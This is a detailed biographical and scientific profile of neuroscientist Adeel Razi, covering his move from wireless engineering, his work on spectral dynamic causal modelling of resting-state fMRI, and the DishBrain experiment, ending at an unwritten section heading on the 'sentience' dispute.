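# Adeel Razi: career and work in computational neuroscience

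## From wireless engineering to a chair in neuroscience

Adeel Razi is Professor of Computational Neuroscience at Monash University in Melbourne, where he directs the Computational Neuroscience Laboratory. He trained as an electrical engineer, wrote a PhD on wireless communication, and moved into brain research in 2012, when he joined Karl Friston's group at University College London. His best-known work concerns dynamic causal modelling (DCM), a statistical method that uses brain recordings to estimate how strongly brain regions influence one another. He helped extend it to scans of people at rest. He has also worked on DishBrain, in which living neurons on an electrode array controlled the paddle in a simulated game, and on brain imaging of people who have taken psychedelic drugs.

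The profile *Adeel Razi, PhD*, on the website of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, the international society for brain-imaging researchers, credits him with fundamental contributions to dynamic causal modelling (DCM). Much of the text matches his Monash biography almost line for line, so it probably began as a self-description and is weak evidence of what other researchers think of his work.

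### Karachi, Aachen, Sydney

Razi comes from Karachi, where he won one of 50 merit places at a state college for pre-engineering studies, according to *Engineering to neuroscience*, a 2022 profile in Monash University's magazine, Monash Lens. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the city's NED University of Engineering and Technology in 2002 and won the university's gold medal. NED then hired him to teach, and he went to RWTH Aachen in Germany on a scholarship for a master's in communications engineering. His March 2006 thesis compared two ways of undoing signal distortion in a mobile-data standard. He also interned in Germany at Infineon and Delphi Delco Electronics, according to LUMS's *Monash University Research Fellow Delivers Talk on Neuroscience-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice of a talk he gave in Lahore.

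In August 2007 he started a PhD under Jinhong Yuan at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He studied mobile networks in which a base station with several antennas sends different data to several phones at once. Because the streams interfere, the station has to shape the outgoing signal so that each phone can pick out its own data.

In *Sum Rates, Rate Allocation, and User Scheduling for Multi-User MIMO Vector Perturbation*, Razi, Ryan and colleagues (2009) studied one scheme for doing this. The station has the channel matrix, which describes how each antenna's signal reaches each phone, and inverts it in advance. Inversion alone can take a lot of power, so the station first adds to each data symbol a complex number with whole-number real and imaginary parts, chosen to make the transmitted signal as weak as possible. Each phone then removes its number by keeping only the remainder.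 Finding the best numbers is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the number of phones grows.

Razi and colleagues derived an expression for the total data rate of such a system, and a simple upper limit that was close to their simulated results once the signal was more than 10 decibels above the noise. They also found that treating every phone as either on or off, instead of tuning each phone's data rate, loses little, at most about 0.3 bits, so the station can concentrate on choosing which phones to serve. An algorithm that adds phones one at a time did nearly as well as trying every combination.

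Razi has said that his PhD had nothing to do with neuroscience, but that the mathematics he used then and uses now are "very, very similar". Both statements seem fair. In the wireless problem, the received signal is $y = Hx + n$, where $x$ is what the station sent, $H$ is the channel and $n$ is noise, and the receiver has to recover $x$. A brain scanner also records a noisy mixture of something hidden. The big difference is that the neuroscientist has to estimate the mixing as well, whereas the engineer knows $H$.

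### Leaving industry

After his PhD, Razi joined Broadcom, the American chip company, to develop Wi-Fi chips, but left after six months. In *A Conversation with Dr. Adeel Razi*, an interview for OHBM's 2025 meeting, he told Steinkamp that the job did have an impact, because anyone browsing the internet on an iPhone is using some of his code. But he wanted to apply his skills to a more pressing cause with a more direct effect, and he settled on understanding the brain.

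Razi was interested in neuroscience before he took the job. Towards the end of his PhD, while visiting a relative in the United States, he went to a Society for Neuroscience conference that happened to be nearby. He saw how the brain works as one of the biggest questions there is, so, as he told Monash Lens, "why not give it a crack?"

He left Broadcom to teach for a year at a university in Karachi and applied for research posts from there. The university was probably NED, which had given him paid study leave for his PhD and where he has held an associate professorship in electronic engineering. He also cold-emailed Friston, the neuroscientist who had introduced DCM in 2003. Friston replied that he had a job opening and gave it to Razi, who says he does not know why.

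The order of these events is clearer than their dates. Razi's biographies give 2012 as both the end of his PhD and the start of his work at UCL, and Dementia Researcher's *Profile* describes him as looking for something new that year after finishing the PhD. That leaves too little time for six months at Broadcom and a year in Karachi. Most likely, he finished the research well before UNSW awarded the degree. His student page at the UNSW Wireless Comms Lab lists papers up to 2010, when he was nearly three years into the PhD, so a finish around the start of 2011 is plausible. That is a guess, though, and neither job has a firm date.

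Razi stayed at UCL's Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging until 2018, working with Friston and with Geraint Rees, a UCL neurologist and neuroscientist. He entered the field through a project on Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys brain cells. He calls the first two years "extremely tough". He knew the mathematics, but medical scientists and engineers use quite different words for the same thing, and it took him a long time to see which problems mattered and where he could contribute. It helped that others in the group had also come from distant fields.

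This made him doubt a common habit of research institutes, which is to put an engineer or a physicist in a room with a biologist and wait for something exciting. In his experience, that often fails. He told Steinkamp that one person has to be comfortable in both subjects, without necessarily mastering either, and that getting there takes time. He bases this view mainly on his own career.

### What the scans measure and what the models add

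Razi had to learn the vocabulary of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, more blood flows there, which changes the amount of oxygen in the blood, and the scanner detects the magnetic effect some seconds later. In a resting-state scan, the person lies in the scanner without a task.

The simplest analysis of such signals from several regions is to compute which of them rise and fall together. This is called functional connectivity, the statistical dependence, usually correlation, between activity in different regions. It does not show which region influences which. If regions A and B have a correlation of 0.6, A may drive B, B may drive A, each may drive the other, or a third region may drive both.

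Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one brain region on another. Four regions have six correlations between them but twelve directed influences, because A's effect on B can differ from B's effect on A. Researchers have to estimate these influences with a model because scans don't measure them directly, and a different model may give different estimates.

These are generative models, which describe mathematically how hidden causes produce the observed data. For fMRI, such a model has equations for how activity in each brain region depends on activity in the others, how that activity alters blood oxygen, and where noise enters. An analyst can use the equations to calculate the data expected from a given set of influences between regions, then work backwards from the real data to the influences that best explain them.

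Specialists disagree about what counts as a generative model. *What is a generative model* (2026), a perspective article that Razi co-wrote, reports a survey of 88 people from the OHBM community. When asked to name one model that is generative and one that is not, some respondents gave DCM as the generative example and others gave it as the non-generative one. A majority (59%) would not count a model as generative if it works only with summary statistics and cannot produce raw data.

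Applied strictly, that rule could exclude spectral DCM, the resting-state version that Razi helped to develop, because it fits the frequency content of the signals rather than their moment-to-moment course. The article's own working definition is wider, and includes any model that specifies a forward scheme from hidden variables and parameters to the observations or to "derived targets", which include spectra. Razi therefore has some stake in which definition is used. But the article also recommends that anyone who uses the term should state what their model generates and where the randomness enters, which would help readers under either definition.

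Razi told Steinkamp that spectral DCM is a very standard kind of model to an engineer and "not very cutting edge", but that it works for the problem. He prefers to start from the biological question, even if the right tool turns out to be linear regression.

### Monash, and who pays for the work

Razi joined Monash as a senior research fellow after leaving UCL in 2018. He had his own laboratory by January 2020, was an associate professor by March 2022, and became a full professor in 2024. Personal fellowships have supported him for most of that time. These competitive grants pay for a researcher's time and staff for a proposed programme, so they reflect what reviewers expected of him more than what he later found.

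The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal funder of university research, gave Razi a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award. *Adeel Razi*, a biography by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), dates the award to 2018. It is very likely the grant listed in ARDC's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award*, an entry in a national grants database. That grant provided A$395,000 from December 2017 to December 2021 for methods of computing directional coupling between brain regions in large resting-state networks. The entry names no investigator, but the subject and dates fit. Its summary describes non-directional analysis as "uninformative", a harsh judgement from a grant applicant, given how much resting-state research consists of such analysis.

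Razi then received a five-year Investigator fellowship, at the Emerging Leadership level, from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), Australia's public funder of medical research. According to the Computational Neuroscience Laboratory's news page, he received the award in May 2020 and the fellowship started in January 2021, which is why some biographies date it to 2020 and others to 2021.

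In May 2021 CIFAR named Razi an Azrieli Global Scholar. The scheme, funded by the Azrieli Foundation, gives early-career researchers mentoring, a place in one of CIFAR's research programmes (Brain, Mind & Consciousness, in his case) and $100,000 in unrestricted research money over two years. Sandusky (2021), in *Meet the newest CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars*, reported that CIFAR chose 19 scholars that year from more than 300 qualified applicants. Razi's term ran from 2021 to 2023, though some later biographical notes, including the one in the 2026 article on generative models, still describe him as a current scholar.

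His largest personal award is a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a four-year grant for mid-career researchers, awarded in the 2025 round. Monash University's *Monash leads Australia with over $13.9M awarded in ARC Future Fellowships* (2025) lists him among 13 recipients at the university. The grant was worth A$1,285,285 when announced and runs from January 2026 to December 2029. According to the summary in the ARC's *Multi-modal generative models of brain function*, Razi plans to combine fMRI, which measures brain activity only indirectly, with electrical and magnetic recordings and with diffusion imaging, which traces the brain's wiring. He intends to validate the resulting models by checking whether they predict behaviour, which is a harder test than fitting the scans they came from.

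Razi was also honoured with an invitation to give a keynote at OHBM's 2025 annual meeting. He announced on social media beforehand that the 45-minute lecture would be on 25 June (Razi, 2025). He had already been a founding member of the society's education committee from 2019 and chair of its Australian chapter for 2024. He planned to trace one theme, "inference engines", from DCM to his psychedelic research, and to cover foundation models for brain imaging, which are large models trained on many datasets before they are adapted to a particular use.

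### The laboratory and its people

Monash University lists three research themes for the laboratory. One uses DCM to build Bayesian models that draw on several kinds of brain recording and show how networks reorganise in disease. Another applies what biologists know about living neural networks to the design of artificial ones, through active inference, Friston's theory that an agent acts so that its sensations match its predictions. The work on cultured neurons is close to this theme, and Australia's Office of National Intelligence funds part of it. The third combines modelling with psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the psychoactive substance in magic mushrooms, to study altered states of consciousness and possible treatments. It includes PsiConnect, the laboratory's imaging study of healthy adults before and after psilocybin.

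Razi's collaborators divide along similar lines. Brett Kagan is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain. Moein Khajehnejad, a research fellow with Razi since May 2023, is also a part-time applied scientist at Cortical Labs, according to a speaker biography for CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience meeting. Katrin Preller, who researches psychedelics in Zurich, was first author of a 2019 paper on LSD and effective connectivity, and Razi was second author.

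The laboratory's own psychedelic research began with Devon Stoliker's PhD, which he started in 2019. Razi supervised it jointly with Gary Egan, a Monash brain-imaging scientist, and Stoliker stayed on as a research fellow. Razi also co-supervises several philosophy students working on subjects such as introspection and meditation. Their main supervisor is Jakob Hohwy, a Monash philosopher, according to the Computational Neuroscience Laboratory's *Research Group*.

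Leonardo Novelli joined the laboratory in November 2020 with a doctorate in complex systems, and works on DCM. *Spectral Dynamic Causal Modelling* (Novelli, Friston and Razi, 2023), a teaching paper on the method and its relation to functional connectivity, illustrates what Razi's role on a recent paper can be. All three conceived the paper. Novelli did the formal analysis, wrote the software, made the figures and wrote the first draft. Friston and Razi reviewed and edited the draft, and Razi also supervised the work and obtained the funding.

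## Modelling directed influence between brain regions with Karl Friston

DCM was nine years old when Razi joined Friston's group. Friston had designed it for experiments with a task. If a volunteer sees a moving pattern at known times, the analyst can enter those times into the equations and work out how the resulting activity spreads. Razi and Friston (2016), in *The connected brain*, a review for signal-processing engineers, give the most widely used form:

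$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \Big(A + \sum_j u_j B^j\Big)x + Cu + w$$

Here $x$ lists the activity of each region, $A$ contains the influences between regions, and $u$ contains the known inputs. $B$ specifies how each input changes those influences, and $C$ specifies where the inputs enter. The last term, $w$, is random fluctuation, which the original 2003 version left out.

A resting scan has no task timings, so $u$ is zero. If $w$ is also zero, nothing sustains the model's activity. With a typical decay rate of one half per second, less than 1% of a region's activity remains after ten seconds, whereas a real brain stays active at rest.

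In 2011 a group that included Friston dealt with this by keeping $w$ and estimating its course through the whole scan, along with the connections. This version, stochastic DCM, works but is slow because it has to recover the hidden activity of every region at every moment.

*A DCM for resting state fMRI* (2014), by Friston, Kahan, Biswal and Razi, introduced a simpler method that became spectral DCM. It estimates only how the strength of the fluctuations varies with frequency, not the fluctuations themselves. The four researchers tested it on simulated data and left comparison with stochastic DCM, and trials in Parkinson's and Huntington's disease, to later papers.

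Friston, Bastos and colleagues had already fitted DCM to the frequency content of steady-state responses in *DCM for complex-valued data* (2012), a paper Razi did not work on. Razi helped adapt the approach to resting fMRI, then led the papers that tested it and applied it to larger networks.

### From connections to spectra

Spectral DCM starts with a simpler equation for the hidden neural activity:

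$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + v$$

The entry $a_{jk}$ is the rate at which region $j$ responds to activity in region $k$, in hertz (per second). A positive entry is excitatory and a negative one inhibitory. The diagonal entries are always negative, so that activity in each region dies away by itself.

Readers can misread those diagonal entries in published DCM tables because SPM, the free software that includes the method, reports $\log(-2a)$ instead of $a$. A printed zero therefore means -0.5 Hz. By that formula, a positive number means faster decay, although Novelli and colleagues state the opposite in a footnote to the 2023 version of their tutorial.

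The term $v$ stands for fluctuations that arise inside each region. Their power follows a power law, $\alpha\omega^{-\beta}$, where $\omega$ is frequency, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength and $\beta$ sets how quickly the power falls at higher frequencies. White noise, which has equal power at every frequency, is the case $\beta = 0$. The model therefore needs only two numbers per region, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, instead of the fluctuations' unknown time course.

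DCM models the blood response with four differential equations, which describe the signal that widens the vessels, blood flow, blood volume and deoxygenated haemoglobin content. The equations' parameters can differ between regions. The modelled response is a delayed, smoothed version of the neural activity. DCM then adds scanner noise, which follows its own power law.

From all this the analyst calculates the cross-spectra. For each pair of regions and each frequency, the cross-spectrum is a complex number. Its size reflects how much activity the two regions share at that frequency, and its angle is the lag between them. The prediction is

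$$G_y = H\,(i\omega I - A)^{-1}\,G_v\,(-i\omega I - A^{T})^{-1}\,H^{\dagger} + G_e$$

From the middle of the formula outwards, $G_v$ contains the spectra of the internal fluctuations, the two inverse matrices spread them through the connections, $H$ applies the blood-flow filter, and $G_e$ adds the scanner noise. The method is fast because the formula does not include the hidden activity $x$.

The "observed" cross-spectra are themselves estimates. In the 2015 paper described below, Razi and his co-authors fitted an autoregressive model, which predicts each image from the four before it, and computed the spectra from that model. They used 32 frequencies, from one cycle in 128 seconds up to half the sampling rate.

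### Two regions, one connection

A constructed example shows where the information about direction sits. Leave out the blood-flow stage and the scanner noise, and suppose that region 1 drives region 2:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each region also receives its own white noise of unit strength. With $d = 0.5 + i\omega$, region 1 has power $1/|d|^2$. Region 2 has the same amount from its own noise, plus $0.16/|d|^4$ from region 1. The cross-spectrum of region 2 with region 1 is $0.4/(d\,|d|^2)$.

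At 0.5 radians per second, or one cycle about every 12.6 seconds, $|d|^2$ is 0.5. The powers are 2 and 2.64, and the cross-spectrum is $0.8 - 0.8i$. Its angle is -45 degrees, so region 2 trails region 1 by an eighth of a cycle, about 1.6 seconds.

If region 2 drives region 1 instead, the cross-spectrum becomes $0.8 + 0.8i$ and region 2 leads. But the ordinary correlation, which compares the two signals at the same instant, is about 0.35 in both cases. The two regions' powers swap, but that is poor evidence of direction, because a region can also have high power when its own fluctuations are strong.

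The example also shows why critics worry about blood flow. If the blood response were 1.6 seconds slower in region 1 than in region 2, the lag at this frequency would disappear, and if it were slower still, region 2 would seem to lead.

DCM deals with this by estimating each region's blood response along with the connections. This can work in principle because the lag produced by a connection varies with frequency, while a plain delay is the same number of seconds at every frequency. The lag from the connection above shrinks from about 1.9 seconds at 0.25 radians per second to 1.1 seconds at 1 radian per second. But real differences in blood flow are more complicated than a plain delay, and the blood response also damps the higher frequencies, so there may not be much signal to distinguish these differences from a connection.

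The alternatives have the same problem, and it is often worse. Novelli and colleagues point out that two groups of people can differ in their correlations just because their blood vessels differ, through age or illness. Razi and Friston make a similar complaint about Granger causality, which infers influence from whether one region's past helps to predict another's present. They write that most of its applications to fMRI either ignore the blood response or treat it as identical everywhere.

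They offer a study of 602 healthy adults aged 18 to 88 as an example of how DCM can separate blood-flow effects from neural ones. Older participants had slower blood responses in all three networks studied. They also had stronger self-inhibition in two of them and a weaker influence of the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention, on the salience network, which picks out important events. Together, the blood-flow and neural estimates accounted for about 30% of the variation in age, so the neural estimates alone would account for less.

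### Free energy and the choice of model

Many different sets of connections can produce similar data. Analysts therefore begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that they set before seeing the data. For connections between regions it normally centres on zero, so an estimate moves away from zero only as far as the data pull it. Fitting the model yields a second distribution, $q$, over the parameters $\theta$ given the data $y$. The software chooses $q$ to make the variational free energy as large as possible:

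$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(y\mid\theta)]}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

Accuracy is how probable the data are, on average, under the fitted parameters. Complexity is how far the fit has moved from the prior. $F$ can never exceed the log evidence, the logarithm of the data's probability under the model as a whole, so analysts use $F$ as a stand-in for the log evidence, which requires too much computation to calculate.

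To test whether a connection exists, an analyst fits the model with and without it and compares the two values of $F$. A difference of 3 corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the model with the higher $F$. Adding a connection always lets the model fit at least as well, but it raises $F$ only if accuracy increases more than complexity.

Free energy has the opposite sign in the literature on the free energy principle, Friston's theory of living systems. There it is complexity minus accuracy, and systems minimise it. The mathematics is the same, but the two conventions are easy to confuse. Even the 2015 paper defines $F$ as above and then, a few lines later, refers to maximising "negative free energy".

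Analysts can use free energy to compare only models of the same data. Swapping one brain region for another changes the data, so the two scores are no longer comparable. An analyst therefore cannot use $F$ to show that they picked the right regions.

Novelli and colleagues show with three simulated brain regions that the largest change in correlation can occur between regions whose connection has not changed. They raised the influence of region 1 on region 2 from 0 to 1 Hz and kept everything else fixed, including the connection between regions 2 and 3. The correlation between regions 1 and 2 rose by 0.51, but the correlation between regions 2 and 3 rose by 0.78.

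Spectral DCM also assumes that the fluctuations in different regions are independent. If a region outside the model drives two regions inside it, their fluctuations are not independent, and the fit may attribute their shared activity to a connection that does not exist. Independence is probably the most serious of the noise assumptions, more so than the exact shape of the power law. Adding regions reduces the risk but requires more computation.

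### The 2015 test

In *Construct validation of a DCM for resting state fMRI* (2015), Razi, Kahan and colleagues compared spectral with stochastic DCM on simulated scans of four regions with known connections. They generated 32 scans at each of eight lengths, from 128 to 1,024 images, with one image every two seconds.

The typical error of spectral DCM fell as the scans got longer. It dropped below 0.1 Hz at 384 images, or about 13 minutes (a caption in the paper gives about 300 images), while the error of stochastic DCM never fell below that level.

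The team chose 0.1 Hz because it is a typical connection strength. This standard is loose because an error as large as a connection can leave even the connection's sign in doubt for any one person.

Comparisons between groups gave better results. The team simulated 24 people with one set of connections and 24 with two of those connections altered, with 512 images per person. Spectral DCM identified only the two altered connections. Stochastic DCM also found both, but flagged a few that had not changed. This result is more relevant because most resting-state studies compare groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers.

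The team generated the data with DCM's own equations, including the blood-flow model that both methods then used to fit the data. The test therefore shows that the fitting works if the brain is roughly as the model describes it. The simulations did depart slightly from one of the model's assumptions, because the fluctuations came from an autoregressive process instead of the model's power law.

Razi and his co-authors also analysed real scans from 22 adults in Oxford, using four regions of the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander. Each scan lasted six minutes and left 175 usable images, less than half the number at which the simulated error became acceptable. The team averaged over participants, which reduces this problem. In the simulations, group averages from 256 images were similar to those from 1,024.

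Both methods indicated that the parietal regions on both sides drive the posterior cingulate cortex, a hub towards the back of the brain. Stochastic DCM indicated that the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front, drives it too, as two earlier studies had, but spectral DCM did not. The true influences between regions in a real brain are unknown, so nobody can say which method was right. The team warned against reading too much into these results, partly because they had chosen three of the four regions by their correlation with the fourth.

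The paper provides only indirect evidence of reliability. The spectral estimates of the strongest connection, from the left parietal region to the right, had the same sign in every participant but one. Each participant was scanned only once, so the paper doesn't show whether a second scan of the same person would give the same number, which matters to anyone who hopes to use DCM on individual patients.

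### Thirty-six regions

Stochastic DCM was too slow to be practical for more than about ten regions. In *Large-scale DCMs for resting-state fMRI* (2017), Razi, Seghier and colleagues modelled up to 36 regions from seven brain networks, using the same Oxford scans. Razi conceived the work with Friston and Rees, did the main analysis and wrote the first draft.

A model with 36 regions has 1,296 entries in $A$, and each scan had only 175 images. To reduce the number of free parameters, the team used a method that Seghier and Friston had published in 2013. It first finds the principal components of the correlations between regions. These components, or "modes", are patterns of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. The prior then allows only connections that link the strongest patterns to one another. Using ten patterns reduces the number of free parameters from 1,296 to 100.

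The reasoning is that a direct influence between two regions is unlikely if their activity is uncorrelated. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it can fail. In the three-region simulation by Novelli and colleagues, a particular setting of the other connections makes the correlation between regions 1 and 3 exactly zero, even though region 1 directly inhibits region 3. The approach is also somewhat circular, because the patterns come from the same scans that the model is then used to explain.

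Free energy improved with the constraint, which supports using it. Under stochastic DCM, free energy peaked at about ten patterns. Under spectral DCM, it levelled off at about ten, so the exact number mattered little. The spectral estimates with and without the constraint correlated at 0.93.

The switch to spectra made the first fit of 36 regions manageable. Each step of the calculation took about 20 minutes, compared with 200 for stochastic DCM, and a fit took 64 to 128 steps, so each person's data took roughly one or two days to fit instead of one or two weeks. Stochastic DCM also failed to reach a solution for three of the 22 participants. The team applied the constraint only after fitting every model without it, but proposed that later users start with about ten patterns to save time.

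For the remaining 19, the average connection strengths from the two methods had a correlation of 0.67. The team calls this high and takes it as evidence that the estimates are valid. But spectral DCM's estimates had a slightly higher correlation, 0.70, with plain functional connectivity. The team finds that unsurprising, because the connections cause the correlations. Still, it suggests that much of what a large DCM recovers is already in the correlation matrix, and that the reason to do the extra work is to learn the direction of an influence and whether it is excitatory or inhibitory, which correlations don't show.

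Razi and colleagues then removed each connection that added more to the model's complexity than to its accuracy. This removed most of the connections in the participant they show. Researchers who work with correlation matrices usually choose a cut-off more or less by hand, so a rule that follows from the model is an improvement, provided the model is about right.

The team had fitted models with up to 64 regions, and computer memory remained the main limit on going further. A rival version, regression DCM, can analyse hundreds of regions in minutes, but it doesn't model hidden neural activity separately from the measured signal or account for differences in blood flow between regions.

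### Later methods at Monash

Spectral DCM reduces a scan to a single set of cross-spectra, which makes sense only if the connections stay the same throughout. Some researchers have therefore avoided it. In *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, the team used an older version of DCM because the spectral version could not capture changes over time. They gave the older model artificial slow waves as if they were task inputs.

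Other researchers have preferred spectral DCM, though not always for the right reason. The method treats neural fluctuations, $v$, as random and describes them by their spectrum. *Effective Connectivity within the Default Mode Network*, a study of 30 healthy people, mistakenly justifies using spectral DCM by saying that it does not treat these fluctuations as random noise.

Razi co-wrote *Dynamic effective connectivity in resting state fMRI* (2018), one reply to the objection about time. Novelli and colleagues describe the general approach, which is to cut the scan into short segments, treat the connections as constant within each, and model how they change from one segment to the next. This answers the objection, but shorter segments contain fewer images, and errors were larger for shorter scans in the 2015 simulations.

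Novelli, Friston and Razi published their tutorial in a journal in 2024 as *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*. They are unusually open about the method's weak points for people who developed it. They also say that functional connectivity is useful for identifying individuals from their brain activity, or for telling two groups apart when it doesn't matter which connection is responsible.

In 2025 Razi worked with Matthew Greaves on anatomical constraints. A modeller can use diffusion imaging to treat direct influence between two regions as less likely where no fibre tract appears between them. This information is separate from the signals that the model has to explain, whereas the patterns in the 2017 paper came from those signals. Diffusion imaging cannot show which way signals travel along a tract, so it does not settle the direction of influence.

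Razi also has a project with Eva Dyer, a machine-learning researcher, to build a foundation model for fMRI. Unlike DCM, such a model does not start from equations for neurons and blood flow. It might predict a person's diagnosis or the next few seconds of a scan very well without containing anything that corresponds to the matrix $A$.

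## DishBrain and the study of biological intelligence

DishBrain, Razi's best-known project outside brain imaging, tested a prediction of Friston's free energy principle on neurons in a dish. Under this principle, a living system behaves as if it were fitting a model to its surroundings, much as a researcher fits a DCM to a brain scan.

The DishBrain project began in Melbourne in 2019 with Cortical Labs, a start-up that wanted to use living neurons for computing. By 2022 the company was working from Monash's neuroscience department. In an interview for CIFAR, Razi told Do (2023) that his role was to provide academic leadership, computational expertise and the theoretical framework.

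*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported the main DishBrain experiment. Its statement of contributions credits Razi with helping to conceive the work, alongside Kagan, Kitchen and Friston, and with reviewing and editing the text. Kagan and Kitchen devised the methods and wrote the software. Kagan also wrote the first draft and did the original analysis, which two others extended. He is the only person credited with supervision. Kagan and Kitchen owned shares in Cortical Labs and had an interest in related patents, while the paper lists no financial interest for Razi.

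### The prediction

A living system has to stay within a limited range of states, as a fish has to stay in water. Friston argues that such a system will look as if it avoids surprise. The surprise of a sensation is defined as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability under the system's model of the world. A sensation with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. Variational free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low.

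Someone who expects a warm room and feels cold can either revise the expectation or turn on the heating. Revising the expectation is perception or learning. Active inference also covers turning on the heating.

The DishBrain team reasoned that if neurons follow this principle, unpredictable input should be enough to shape their behaviour. A network that receives unpredictable stimulation after one kind of activity should shift towards activity that prevents that stimulation. This approach was also convenient because the team had no access to dopamine systems or anything else that could give the cells an incentive in real time, as Kagan explained in Monash University's 2022 press release, *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*.

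### Eight electrodes and a paddle

The team grew about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos, or about a million human cells derived from stem cells, on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes. The software recorded from 1,024 of the electrodes, stimulated the cells through eight, and ran a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a paddle returns a ball.

The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position along the paddle's line of movement. The pulse rate indicated distance, rising from 4 pulses a second with the ball at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the electrical spikes in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active. It also scaled the counts so that a culture naturally more active on one side would not push the paddle in one direction.

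After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

The cells had no screen, and these pulses were the only thing in the dish that corresponded to a game. A programmer could have displayed the same inputs and outputs as a different task. The experiment can only show whether the cultures' activity changed in a way that made hits more frequent.

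### What 399 sessions showed

Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes with the last 15, using the average number of hits per rally:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | First 5 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 |
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Chips with fluid but no cells (6 chips) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
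| Neurons without stimulation (20 cultures) | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Simulated random noise (3 seeds) | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Only the stimulated neurons improved significantly. In the last 15 minutes, human cultures made about one more hit every four rallies than chips without cells, and mouse cultures about one more every seven. In these comparisons, Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, was 0.83 for human cultures and 0.55 for mouse cultures. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. But the play was still poor, with human cultures missing 48% of serves outright, compared with 53% for chips without cells.

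The human cultures also started badly, with significantly fewer hits than chips without cells. The team suggests that the cultures were controlling the paddle poorly at first, or perhaps exploring. The bad start makes their improvement look bigger than their final advantage over the controls. The main text also says they started significantly worse than the mouse cultures, but the supplementary table gives p = 0.08 for that comparison, above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

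The statistics probably overstate the certainty of the results because the main analysis counted each session as a separate observation, although the 239 sessions of play by living neurons came from 20 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The team didn't randomise the experiments, though it did hide the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

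The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned and seemed to relearn the task in each session. The team attributes this to its use of cortical cells, because the cortex does not specialise in long-term memory.

Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, called the work robust and interesting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She said it was "not a surprise", however, because networks of neurons in the brain also change their firing in response to input and feedback.

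### Free energy or ordinary plasticity?

In another 486 sessions, the team varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the standard feedback. A second had silence after a miss and no special burst after a hit. In a third, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle, so the cultures received information about its position but no feedback.

In the last 15 minutes, the cultures scored 43% above their resting level with standard feedback, 21% with silence and 8% with no feedback. Only the group with standard feedback improved significantly over the session. This is good evidence that feedback matters. The 21% with silence is less impressive, because in a related comparison kidney cells, which do not fire, scored 19% above their resting level and chips without cells scored 14% above theirs.

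Silence is an awkward case for the theory because it is about as predictable as input can be. Critics of the free energy principle have long objected that a creature that avoids surprise should look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that the creature's model includes expectations of food and light, so the room would surprise it. For the cultures, Kagan and colleagues instead point out that the ball restarts in a random direction after the silence, so a miss still leads to less predictable input than a hit. This is reasonable, but they offer it as an interpretation of the result, and it would be more persuasive as a prediction made beforehand.

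The team also measured the entropy of the cultures' firing as a stand-in for surprise. As predicted, entropy rose after unpredictable stimulation. But once the team adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy was even higher after silence, which produced less learning. The adjustment may partly explain this result, because entropy per spike tends to rise when firing becomes rarer, and cells may fire less when stimulation stops.

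The main result also has a simpler explanation. In Hebbian plasticity, connections between neurons that fire together get stronger. The burst after a hit could strengthen whichever connections had just been active, while four seconds of random pulses could disrupt the connections that had led to a miss. Kagan and colleagues describe this possibility and suggest that it may be the mechanism behind the free energy account. If so, the experiment doesn't favour the free energy principle over ordinary plasticity, because the same result would be expected under both.

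The experiment also does not isolate unpredictability, because the stimulation after a miss was stronger, slower and forty times longer than the burst after a hit. A better test would deliver the same number of pulses at the same voltage after every miss, in a fixed pattern for some cultures and a random one for others. If only the random pattern produced learning, that would support the theory. Researchers could also fit rival models of learning to the recordings and compare their free energy, as Razi does with brain scans. The team did not do this, and calls its results "not conclusive".

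### A theory or a lens

In 2025, Razi described the free energy principle rather differently, telling Steinkamp that he sees it as "a generative lens, rather than a testable hypothesis, per se". He thinks its strength is that it produces ideas and treats perception, action and learning as problems of inference. He said that criticism often comes from misunderstanding its scope or applying it too widely.

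But the 2022 paper presents the DishBrain sessions as a test of the principle's predictions, and according to the press release, the research supports the principle. The two positions are compatible only if the principle is a framework and the testable claims belong to particular models built within it. Many scientific frameworks work like this. But if a failed experiment would have counted only against a particular model, a successful one can count only in favour of that model. On Razi's 2025 view, DishBrain could show that the principle is useful for generating experiments, but not that it is true.

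### The dispute over "sentience"

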